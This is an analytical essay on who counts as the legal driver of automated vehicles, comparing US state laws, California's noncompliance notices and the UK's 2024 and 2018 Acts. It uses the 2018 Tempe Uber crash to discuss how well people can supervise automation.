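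The state's motor vehicle department (TxDMV) has added a third candidate for operator. Its handout for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), defines the operator as "the entity or person who causes the Automated Driving System to engage". For a driverless taxi, the department presumably means the company, because it adds that the operator is generally responsible for meeting the authorization requirements. Read literally, the definition could also cover a passenger who taps a button to start the ride. Police officers are more likely to have read the handout than the statute, although the statute prevails if the two conflict.

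None of these rules makes a company liable for an injury. House Bill 5117, also before the Texas Legislature in 2025, would have made the system's manufacturer the operator "solely for the purpose of determining liability in the event of a collision". This would have limited the fiction to damages claims, whereas the 2017 law had used the same word, "solely", to limit it to traffic law. Senate Bill 2807 rewrote the section that the House bill would have amended but included no rule on who pays after a collision.

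### Florida and Tennessee

Florida's rule is narrower. Under section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes, *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), the engaged system "shall be deemed to be the operator" for purposes of chapter 316, the state's traffic code, unless the context requires otherwise. The section does not specify who receives a citation when the deemed operator is a computer.

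Under the Tennessee Code's *Liability for accidents involving an ADS-operated vehicle* (2018), the automated driving system (ADS) counts as the driver when a court decides whether the vehicle's owner or lessee is liable for an injury, a death or property damage. It also counts as the driver for traffic violations. Both rules apply only if the system was fully engaged and "operated reasonably and in compliance with manufacturer instructions and warnings". The section does not change product liability law or the common law.

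| Law | Who is the operator | For what purpose | Who gets the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2017 | The system's owner | Traffic and vehicle law only | The system's owner |
| Texas, 2025 | The system | Traffic and vehicle law, and perhaps more | The vehicle's owner or the authorization holder |
| Texas House Bill 5117 | The system's manufacturer | Liability for a collision only | Not covered |
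| Florida | The system | The traffic code | Not specified |
| Tennessee | The system, if properly used | The owner's or lessee's liability, and traffic law | Not specified |

### One crash under three laws

Suppose a woman sends her empty driverless car to collect a friend. At a junction, the software misjudges a gap, and the car turns across the path of a cyclist who has the right of way, injuring him badly. The owner had installed every update and kept the sensors clean. If a human driver had made that turn, a court would almost certainly find them negligent.

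In Texas the police can send the owner a ticket for failing to yield. This misplaces fault in a small way, because she could not have prevented the turn and a fine will not improve the software. The cyclist then sues her for his injuries. The 2017 rule made her the operator only for traffic law, and under the 2025 rule she can reply that the statute names the system as operator. Under either rule, he has to show that she herself was careless, for example in maintaining the car, and she was not.

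Her insurance may not help the cyclist either. Texas requires the same liability cover for a driverless car as for an ordinary one, according to IIHS. But liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes, so if she owes him nothing, her insurer probably owes him nothing.

Florida's fiction is part of the traffic code, so it does not directly settle the cyclist's claim. He could also argue that Florida's dangerous-instrumentality doctrine covers an owner who entrusts her car to software. A court might accept this argument, which may be unavailable in other states. But the doctrine makes an owner liable for a driver's negligence, and nobody was driving. The court would have to judge the turn as if a person had made it, a new fiction that section 316.85 does not contain.

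Tennessee protects this owner most clearly. Because she used the system as the manufacturer instructed, the law treats the system as the driver in deciding whether she is liable. The cyclist could use the clause to argue that an owner answers for whoever drives her car, but he would again have to show that the driver was negligent. If she had ignored a warning that a camera was failing, she would have lost the protection. This condition gives owners a reason to maintain their cars, though ordinary negligence law already does.

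In all three states, then, the law can treat a machine that owns nothing as the driver, in place of a person. The cyclist's best remaining claim is probably against the developer, and none of the three statutes makes that claim easier. He would normally have to prove a defect, not just that the car drove badly. A court judges a human driver on the one turn that caused the injury, however good the driver's record, but it usually judges a product on its design. The developer could argue that its system crashes less often than people do, and that no practical change would have prevented this turn without causing worse mistakes elsewhere.

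A court might reject that argument and infer a defect from the turn itself. If it accepted the argument, the cyclist would have no one to sue for a turn for which a human driver would have had to compensate him, which would be a liability gap. House Bill 5117 would have helped him by deeming the manufacturer the operator, so that he could base his claim on the driving without challenging the code. He might still have had to persuade the court to treat a software error as the manufacturer's carelessness, because the bill did not deem anyone at fault.

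The gap is smaller for a robotaxi, since the same company may develop the system, own the car and carry large insurance. Florida requires at least $1 million of coverage for driverless cars on ride-hailing networks. Texas Senate Bill 2807 applies the state's own insurance minimums through another legal fiction, by treating the automated vehicle as a ride-hailing company's driver. Texas traffic law instead treats the software as the operator.

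### A company that volunteers to be the driver

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), a model law for states to adopt, makes a company the only legal driver of certain vehicles whenever they drive themselves. The company declares to the state that it is an "automated-driving provider" and designates the vehicles it will answer for. To qualify, it must have played a substantial part in developing an automated driving system, filed a safety report on one with the federal road safety regulator, or registered with that regulator as a manufacturer.

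A company becomes a provider only by choice, but developers have a reason to make sure there is one, because an owner cannot register an automated vehicle that no provider has designated. If a developer refused to be the driver and found nobody else willing, its customers could not legally use its cars on the road. Britain similarly requires a company to come forward before a car can qualify as self-driving.

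The provider must take reasonable steps to make its vehicles obey the rules of the road, and it is responsible for violations even if it took those steps. The drafters write that the provider "should receive the speeding ticket". This makes a party that can change the software responsible, whereas the Texas rule makes a private owner pay the fine.

The model law does less for the injured cyclist. It makes the provider the driver under the state's vehicle code and preserves remedies under other law, but it does not make the provider pay for crashes. A court would still have to decide whether the car's legal driver is also the person who drove it negligently. The cyclist would at least know whom to sue and how. Every provider must irrevocably appoint a state agency to receive court papers in lawsuits over its vehicles' automated driving, which matters if the company is based abroad.

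The drafters also dealt with a problem in the Texas, Florida and Tennessee rules, under which the system is the operator only while it is engaged. In October 2021 a test vehicle run by the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that small rounding errors had caused the driving system to shut itself down, and that the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Under a rule that depends on engagement, the system would no longer have been the operator when the car crashed. If someone had been in the driver's seat, the law might have made that person the operator for those seconds.

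Under the model law, automated operation continues until a human ends it, so a system's failure does not by itself transfer its legal role. The drafters say that if a person reasonably takes the wheel to avoid an imminent danger the system has caused, courts may deem automated operation to continue until the danger has passed.

### The car that police could not ticket

California had allowed driverless cars on its roads without giving police a way to ticket them for moving violations. In 2024, it was unclear whether San Francisco police could cite a driverless car for such a violation, and whom they would cite, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024). The state's motor vehicle department told the Los Angeles Times that "existing citations must be issued to a licensed person" (*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*,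 2026).

A city can collect parking fines for a driverless car from whoever is responsible for it. *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (Gazetteer SF, 2026) counts 589 San Francisco tickets for the robotaxi company Waymo in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 19, 2026. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) puts the fines since January 2025 at $957,008. Waymo paid for parking violations such as blocking a bike lane, but nobody got a ticket when one of its cars made an illegal turn.

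In September 2025, officers on a drunk-driving patrol in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. The car pulled over for their lights and siren, and they reached a company representative through the car's two-way communication system, according to Particle News' *California police pull over driverless Waymo after illegal U-turn*. They let the car go without a ticket because their citation forms had no place for a car without a driver.

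California had already passed a law, Assembly Bill 1777, to deal with this, but the relevant part was not yet in force. Under the April 2024 version of the bill, police would have issued ordinary citations to the manufacturer whenever the driving technology was engaged, even with a person in the driver's seat. The manufacturer could have contested a citation and, if convicted, would have had 60 days to fix the error. Philip Ting, the bill's author, said it would treat driverless cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel".

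The committee's analysts noted that this fiction fitted awkwardly with the rest of traffic law. A moving violation puts points on a driver's record, which raise insurance costs and can lead to a suspended licence, and it was unclear how points would apply to a driverless car. They also noted that manufacturers certify that their cars can obey every rule of the road, so any citable offence would in theory prove that the company had broken the terms of its permit.

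The Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, also objected. Writing for the Council in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024*, Jasperson (2024) argued that traffic courts were the wrong place to deal with manufacturers. Courts make people pay by garnishing wages, intercepting tax refunds and suspending licences, and it is unclear whether these methods work on a carmaker. Citations might never reach the right office, so unpaid fines would pile up while the faulty cars kept driving. The Council preferred an administrative process run by the motor vehicle department, and dropped its opposition after amendments removed the courts from the bill.

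Some of this is unconvincing, since companies routinely pay fines. Waymo pays its parking tickets through a city programme for fleets, and Texas sends traffic citations to businesses. The Council had a better point about speed, because a regulator that hears about a software fault directly can act on the whole fleet without waiting for a conviction.

### What a notice of noncompliance does

Since July 1, 2026, California police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. Under section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code, the notice must identify the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's licence plate. The notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute what happened.

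The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains the procedure to manufacturers. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. Otherwise the police send it to an address the manufacturer has given them. The manufacturer must report the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the car seemed to put someone in danger. A company that fails to report may face restrictions on its driverless permit or lose it.

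The department then reviews the incident, investigates if necessary, and decides what the manufacturer has to correct. It can restrict or suspend the permit if the manufacturer cannot fix the problem or keeps breaking the rules. The notices carry no fine and no points, although KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* calls them tickets. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation told legislators in June that a notice carried no specified penalties and that it was unclear what, if anything, the department would do about one.

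The main weakness is probably the department's reliance on manufacturers to pass on notices about their own cars, rather than the lack of a fine. Waymo's parking tickets have multiplied despite fines averaging about $115 each, although its fleet has grown too. A company that runs thousands of cars has much more to fear from losing access to a city, but that threat depends on the department knowing what the cars have done. Police do not have to send the department a copy of a notice, and the committee found no clear way for them to check that the manufacturer has passed it on. Requiring police to send a copy would take little effort and would remove most of the manufacturer's incentive to withhold a notice.

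The California DMV requires manufacturers to report the notices, but no figure for the number issued since July appears to be public, so it is too early to judge whether they have changed how the cars drive.

Until 2026 the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it had acted against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. After Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the department settled for a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. That October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the victim 20 feet. The department took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. Regulations adopted in April 2026 added milder measures, including limits on fleet size, hours and the types of road a company may use.

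On November 11, 2026, the department banned Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and that another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the construction site. It then suspended freeway driving in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). By the end of the month, it had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

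Texas would have found it harder to order Waymo off the freeways in Austin. Under Senate Bill 2807, before the motor vehicle department restricts or suspends a company's authorization, it must determine that a vehicle is unsafe and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, and then give the company a reasonable time to correct the problem. The company can ask for a review and then a hearing, and any restriction lapses if the hearing does not take place within 60 days of the department's final decision.

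## Britain's split between the person in the car, the company and the insurer

Texas names a single operator for a self-driving car, while Britain divides the driver's responsibilities among several designated parties. The person in the driving seat keeps some of them, a company answers to a regulator for how the car drives, and an insurer compensates people the car injures. Most of these rules are in UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), which builds on a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart. The insurance rules date from 2018. Much of the 2024 Act still depends on regulations that the government has not yet made.

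### What the person in the seat still answers for

Some self-driving features need a person on hand who can take over. While such a feature is engaged, the Act calls that person the user-in-charge if they are in the vehicle and in position to control it but are not controlling it. Section 47 gives them immunity from offences arising from the way the car drives, so a court cannot convict them because the software ran a red light. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that they have this immunity because the government will have judged the car able to drive safely and lawfully with nobody monitoring it.

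For everything else, section 49 deems the user-in-charge to be the driver for the purposes of any enactment, so they need a licence and must stay under the alcohol limit. But it does not treat them as having brought about the car's behaviour unless they actually did. Parliament wrote that limit into the statute, whereas in *Fowler* the Supreme Court had to work out for itself how far a fiction went. A user who climbs into the back seat keeps the driver's duties until somebody else takes over or the feature is switched off, but apparently loses the immunity, which covers only someone in position to take control.

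Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations:

- The car has asked the user to take over and the time for doing so has run out.
- The user has voluntarily left the car where it is illegally parked or stopped.
- The car has used a road without paying a toll or charge, such as London's congestion charge.
- The user has tampered with the car, or knows that someone else has, so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

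The Act also makes it an offence to use an automated vehicle if its dangerous state would have been obvious to a careful user when the feature was engaged. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills somebody. An owner who sets off with a smashed sensor could therefore be guilty even though the software was driving.

### What the company answers for

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company or individual responsible for ensuring that it continues to drive itself safely and legally. The entity will presumably be the manufacturer or the developer of the driving system. It must be of good repute and have enough money to keep the software updated and pay any penalties.

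This company does not take over the driver's offences. Under section 44, the vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if an imaginary individual in control of it would have committed an offence through the way it behaved. The court or regulator must assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind, which rules out offences that depend on knowledge or intent. An infraction is not a crime, and the company is not convicted, but the regulator can order the company to fix the problem, make it compensate other road users, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.

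The Act calls the first three of these "civil sanctions", a confusing name for penalties that come from a regulator and are not damages that a victim wins in court. A redress notice comes closest to damages because it can require the company to pay road users, who can recover the money as a debt, for loss or for "inconvenience or annoyance". But only the government can issue a redress notice, and it does not have to.

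The company commits an offence if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it has to provide, unless it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence for an individual is five years, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who consent to the offence are also guilty. So is the person the company has nominated to be responsible for the information, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions themselves. A court must ignore the company's defence when it judges the nominated person, so it could convict that person and acquit the company.

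Cars that can drive with nobody in the driving seat must also have a licensed operator, which detects and responds to problems during the journey. Running such a car without one is a crime. The operator might send help to a stranded car or send guidance to its software remotely. The regulator cannot use civil sanctions against the self-driving entity for an infraction caused entirely by the operator's breach of its licensing rules, but it can if the breach was only part of the cause.

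| Designated party | Answers for | Type of liability |
|---|---|---|
| User-in-charge | Being fit and licensed to drive, tolls, and driving after the time to take over has run out | Criminal |
| Self-driving entity | The car's traffic infractions and continuing safety | Regulatory |
| Licensed operator | Problems on journeys with no user-in-charge | Regulatory |
| Self-driving entity or operator | False or missing safety information | Criminal |
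| Insurer | Injury and property damage the car causes while driving itself | Civil |

The Law Commissions preferred regulatory penalties because prosecutions can be expensive, slow and uncertain. California's Judicial Council similarly preferred to keep carmakers out of traffic court. The obvious objection is that a person who drove as badly as the software could go to prison, while a company that was honest with the regulator would at worst pay a fine and lose its authorisation. For a company whose business depends on that authorisation, losing it may be the greater threat. The fines are harder to judge because the government has not set the maximum. The Department for Transport is considering a fixed sum, a share of turnover, or whichever of the two is higher.

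### When the car asks the person to take over

A car may reach conditions its software cannot handle. It then issues a transition demand, which tells the user-in-charge to take control within a set time, called the transition period. The 2024 Act sets out what should happen next, though regulations must supply the detail:

1. The car issues a demand that anyone who could legally be its user-in-charge can perceive, including disabled people.
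2. It keeps driving safely and legally during the transition period, and the user keeps the immunity.
3. If the user takes control, they become an ordinary driver. They are still immune if an offence results from something the car did earlier, as long as they now drive as carefully and competently as the circumstances allow.
4. If the period ends first, the car gives another alert and the immunity ends, even if nobody has taken control.
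5. The car must then deal safely with the user's failure to respond, for example by stopping.

The Act does not set the length of the period. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least 10 seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop. A newer draft UN regulation lets the manufacturer justify its own figure, and the department has asked whether Britain should set a minimum.

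A user who is asleep when the demand comes probably remains the user-in-charge and keeps the immunity during the transition period. The department says users must stay awake, but the Act's definition seems to depend on where a person is sitting, not on how alert they are. Once that period ends, section 49 treats the user like a driver who behaved in the same way, and a driver who slept at the wheel would probably be guilty of careless or dangerous driving. The department goes further and describes the user as responsible for the car's driving from that point.

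The sleeper regains the immunity if the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with their lack of response, for instance by swerving when it should have stopped. They only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

A distracted user is in a better position than a sleeping one. The department would let them watch a film on the car's built-in screen, which would switch off when the car issued a demand to take over. Using a mobile phone would still be illegal. If they take the wheel in time but the car has already put them too close to a lorry to avoid it, they are immune. If they ignore the demand because they want to finish the film on a tablet, they are in much the same position as the sleeper.

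The failed alert is the most troubling case. The immunity ends only if the car issued its demand in accordance with the authorisation requirements, so a user who missed the demand because of a broken speaker should not be responsible. But the user has to prove that the alert failed. The car's data might show that the software issued a demand without showing that the speaker worked, and the company that controls the data has an interest in blaming the user. If the user cannot prove the failure, the law may hold them responsible for a fault that only the company could have prevented. Making the prosecution prove that the alert worked, once the user has raised some evidence that it did not, would reduce that risk and match the rule on unsafe stops.

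### The insurer pays first

A separate law, UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018), covers compensation for victims. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the damage. In Texas, the cyclist injured when an empty car turned across his path would probably have to prove that the car was defective. In Britain, if the Act covered the car, he would have to prove only that it caused the accident while driving itself.

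The legal scholar James Goudkamp explains in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* why Parliament did not leave victims to sue the manufacturer. Victims might struggle to find out which company in a corporate group was responsible, and that company might be based abroad. Product liability claims in Britain are also expensive and seldom succeed. The government considered having injured people claim on their own insurance, but thought this would be too disruptive and costly.

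The 2018 Act has its own legal fictions. When relatives claim for a death, it treats the damage as caused by the insurer's "wrongful act, neglect or default", although the insurer has done nothing wrong. This brings the claim under existing fatal accidents law without treating the insurer as the driver.

After settling with the victim, the insurer has two years to claim against anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as another driver or the car's producer. The insurer, which can afford experts, therefore takes on the hard argument about defective software instead of the injured person. But if nobody else was legally at fault, or the insurer cannot prove it, the insurer bears the cost, and ultimately so do people who pay premiums in Britain, even if the software came from abroad.

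Recourse also depends on evidence. The Law Commissions recommended that cars record when self-driving starts and stops, when they issue transition demands and when they detect a collision. They wanted companies to keep the data for 39 months, which covers the usual three-year limit for injury claims plus three months to retrieve the data. They also wanted companies to have a duty to disclose the data to insurers where a claim requires it. The government accepts the case for disclosure but had not made disclosure compulsory when it published its call for evidence.

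### Who and what the insurance leaves out

The insurer is liable to the person in the driving seat, whom ordinary compulsory motor insurance does not protect. The exception is an accident wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. The policy can also exclude an insured person's injuries if they result from software changes the person knew the policy banned, or from the person's failure to install safety-critical updates. The insurer must still pay other victims, but may recover the money from the insured person responsible.

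The Act does not cover damage to the automated car, to goods it carries for payment or to property in the insured person's custody. Liability for other property damage is capped, at £1.2 million when Goudkamp wrote. The Act also excludes purely financial losses, so a shop that loses a day's trade because a robotaxi blocked its street has no claim under the Act. A redress notice might help if the shop counts as a road user.

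The Act has a more serious gap for uninsured cars. It makes the owner liable if the vehicle is exempt from compulsory insurance, as some public vehicles are, but it makes nobody liable if the owner has broken the law by not insuring. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers, had no arrangement for automated cars when Goudkamp wrote. The government says it is working on one with the Bureau.

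Goudkamp also objects that the Act covers only cars that do not need monitoring. If a car with less capable software suddenly swerves into a pedestrian, and its driver was watching carefully but had no time to react, the pedestrian cannot use the 2018 Act and the driver was not at fault. That leaves only the kind of product claim that Parliament wanted to spare victims. Even with a more capable car, an insurer may argue that a person was driving during a handover, especially if that person is the injured claimant. Having one insurer cover both the person and the car reduces such disputes but does not end them.

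The rules for careless victims are particularly muddled. The Act treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault, so that a court can reduce the damages of a pedestrian who stepped out without looking. But it requires the court to make the same reduction as in a claim against somebody other than the insurer or owner, without specifying who that is. Goudkamp suggests imagining a human who drove exactly as the car did. He thinks it might have been better to ignore the victim's carelessness or, as the New South Wales court did in *Axiak*, to judge only how careless the victim was. The Law Commissions agreed that the provisions were complex but did not make amending them a priority, because no cases had yet tested them.

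### How much of this is in force

The insurance provisions have been in force since April 2021, but the government cannot authorise any vehicle under the 2024 Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Consultation on a draft ran until September 9, 2026. Until a vehicle is authorised, there can be no user-in-charge, and therefore no immunity.

Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that rules for passenger service permits took effect on May 15 and that applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later. By late July, the government had not yet responded to the call for evidence on the wider framework, which closed on March 5. From January 7, 2027, companies may not use terms such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a vehicle to British users unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself.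 The full regime still needs rules on authorisation, operators, data and penalties.

Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, with a licensed driver in every car. Transport for London had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*. The companies used the older minicab licensing system. As Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, that system requires the driver to stay ready to intervene and keeps them legally responsible even while the software drives. At the time, no company had completed the first stage of the new permit process in London.

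The government grants those permits, but TfL must consent to any service in London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for TfL to take over the power entirely. The committee doubted that safety results from American cities would apply to London's more complex roads.

For now, the driver in a London robotaxi has none of the protection that the 2024 Act provides for a user-in-charge. The insurer-pays-first rule presumably does not apply either, because the car needs monitoring. A pedestrian hit by the car would then normally have to show that the driver was careless or the car was defective.

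## The safety driver convicted after the Tempe crash

Arizona has already prosecuted someone in much the same position as London's robotaxi drivers. On the night of March 18, 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was in the driving seat of a Volvo in which Uber was testing an automated driving system. The car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Vasquez pleaded guilty to a crime, and Uber was never charged.

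Arizona had no special rule about who counts as the driver of a test car. An order the governor signed 17 days before the crash applied the state's existing laws to test cars with a person inside. Those laws require drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and forbid them to watch video. Treating the person in the driver's seat as the driver therefore made her responsible for obeying both rules, even though software was driving the car.

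### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk and had methamphetamine in her blood.

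| Seconds before impact | The driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts it will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
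| 1.5 | Returns to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Returns to "bicycle", now in the car's path, and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The system never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber had not designed the system to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to watch for them.

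Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car could brake hard only if that would avoid the crash altogether, not if it would merely reduce the speed of impact.

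The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. By December 2018 Uber had solved both technical problems and was testing with Volvo's braking switched on, which suggests it could have done so before the crash.

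### What Vasquez and Uber each did

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time, according to the NTSB. Vasquez's personal phone was streaming the talent show *The Voice* throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. One of those glances lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg a lap later.

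The NTSB concluded that she had been looking at her personal phone. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* reports that her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told investigators she was using the car's tablet, which recorded no input from her at the time. If her lawyers were right, she was distracted by a work tool but was still looking away from the road.

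When Vasquez began training, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both tasks to one person and replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more cars. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said his colleagues were "very uneasy" about the change, according to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022). Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photos with their phones said they would not have done it with a second person in the car.

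Uber filmed each operator but rarely checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, fired nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. Five days before Herzberg died, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives urging them to put a second operator back in each car. Uber did so after the crash, and also installed cameras that sound a chime and send a report to a supervisor when the operator in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

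The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to deal with their inattention as contributing factors. These were safety findings. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in claims for damages.

### The charges and the settlement

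Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so they asked neighbouring Yavapai County to decide on charges. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driving seat would or should have seen. Further investigation of that question would concern only Vasquez.

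In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a possible eight-year prison sentence, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence of recklessly putting someone at risk, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how much attention the law can require of someone supervising a self-driving car. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether a backup driver can reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

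Compensation came much faster, with Uber settling with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reported that the terms were undisclosed. Herzberg's daughter told Wired that she and Herzberg's husband received in the "low millions", and Uber later settled with Herzberg's parents and son. Operators earned about $20 to $24 an hour, so the family could not have collected that much from Vasquez.

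A solvent company paid, so there was no liability gap. But the only person a court punished was the safety driver, who had the least say over how Uber ran its tests.

### A crumple zone, or a job left undone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly attribute responsibility for an automated system's behaviour to a human who had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

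Much of the Tempe case fits. Vasquez did not choose to work alone, and she did not switch off Volvo's automatic braking or design software that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. The car's only warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, told the judge that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen."

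The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. This is a good answer to the claim that Vasquez had little control. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view, and Uber was paying her to use them. She could probably have prevented Herzberg's death by looking up a few seconds earlier.

Vasquez was therefore rightly blamed. But Uber could also have prevented the death, and it had far more opportunities. Brady's argument justifies punishing Vasquez but gives no reason to excuse Uber. A human supervisor's failure does not remove the need to ask why the system depended so heavily on that person.

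### How well people watch machines

Brady's argument also depends on people being able to keep watching if they try. The NTSB reviewed research on automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying close attention to a machine that usually works, and concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. They get worse at it as failures become rarer.

In one study the NTSB cited, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 33% of those faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught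 nearly all the faults the system missed.

That second result helps Brady, because it suggests that people can monitor automation well when they have nothing else to do. But Uber had given Vasquez a second task when it took away her partner. The laboratory automation also failed every few minutes, whereas Vasquez had driven her loop more than 70 times and her car signaled her to take over only once in 39 minutes that night. The experiment probably understates how hard it is to stay alert for a failure that may not come for weeks.

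Google had similar trouble in 2013 when, according to Wired, it let employees commute in self-driving cars and told them to watch the road. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google ended the trial within weeks. Fear of punishment might keep people more alert, but some of Uber's operators used their phones even though they knew they could lose a well-paid job for it.

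The human-factors site Visual Expert argues that the NTSB contradicted its own analysis by describing how badly people supervise automation and then blaming Vasquez. The two findings are compatible if we distinguish lapses of attention from choices. Anyone's mind may wander on the seventieth lap, and a company should plan for that, but if Vasquez was watching a television show she had started before the lap began, that was a choice.

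An AI agent can be easier to supervise in one respect than a car travelling at 45 mph, which cannot wait for an answer. The agent can ask before it sends a message or deletes a file, and do nothing until someone replies, but it may ask very often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

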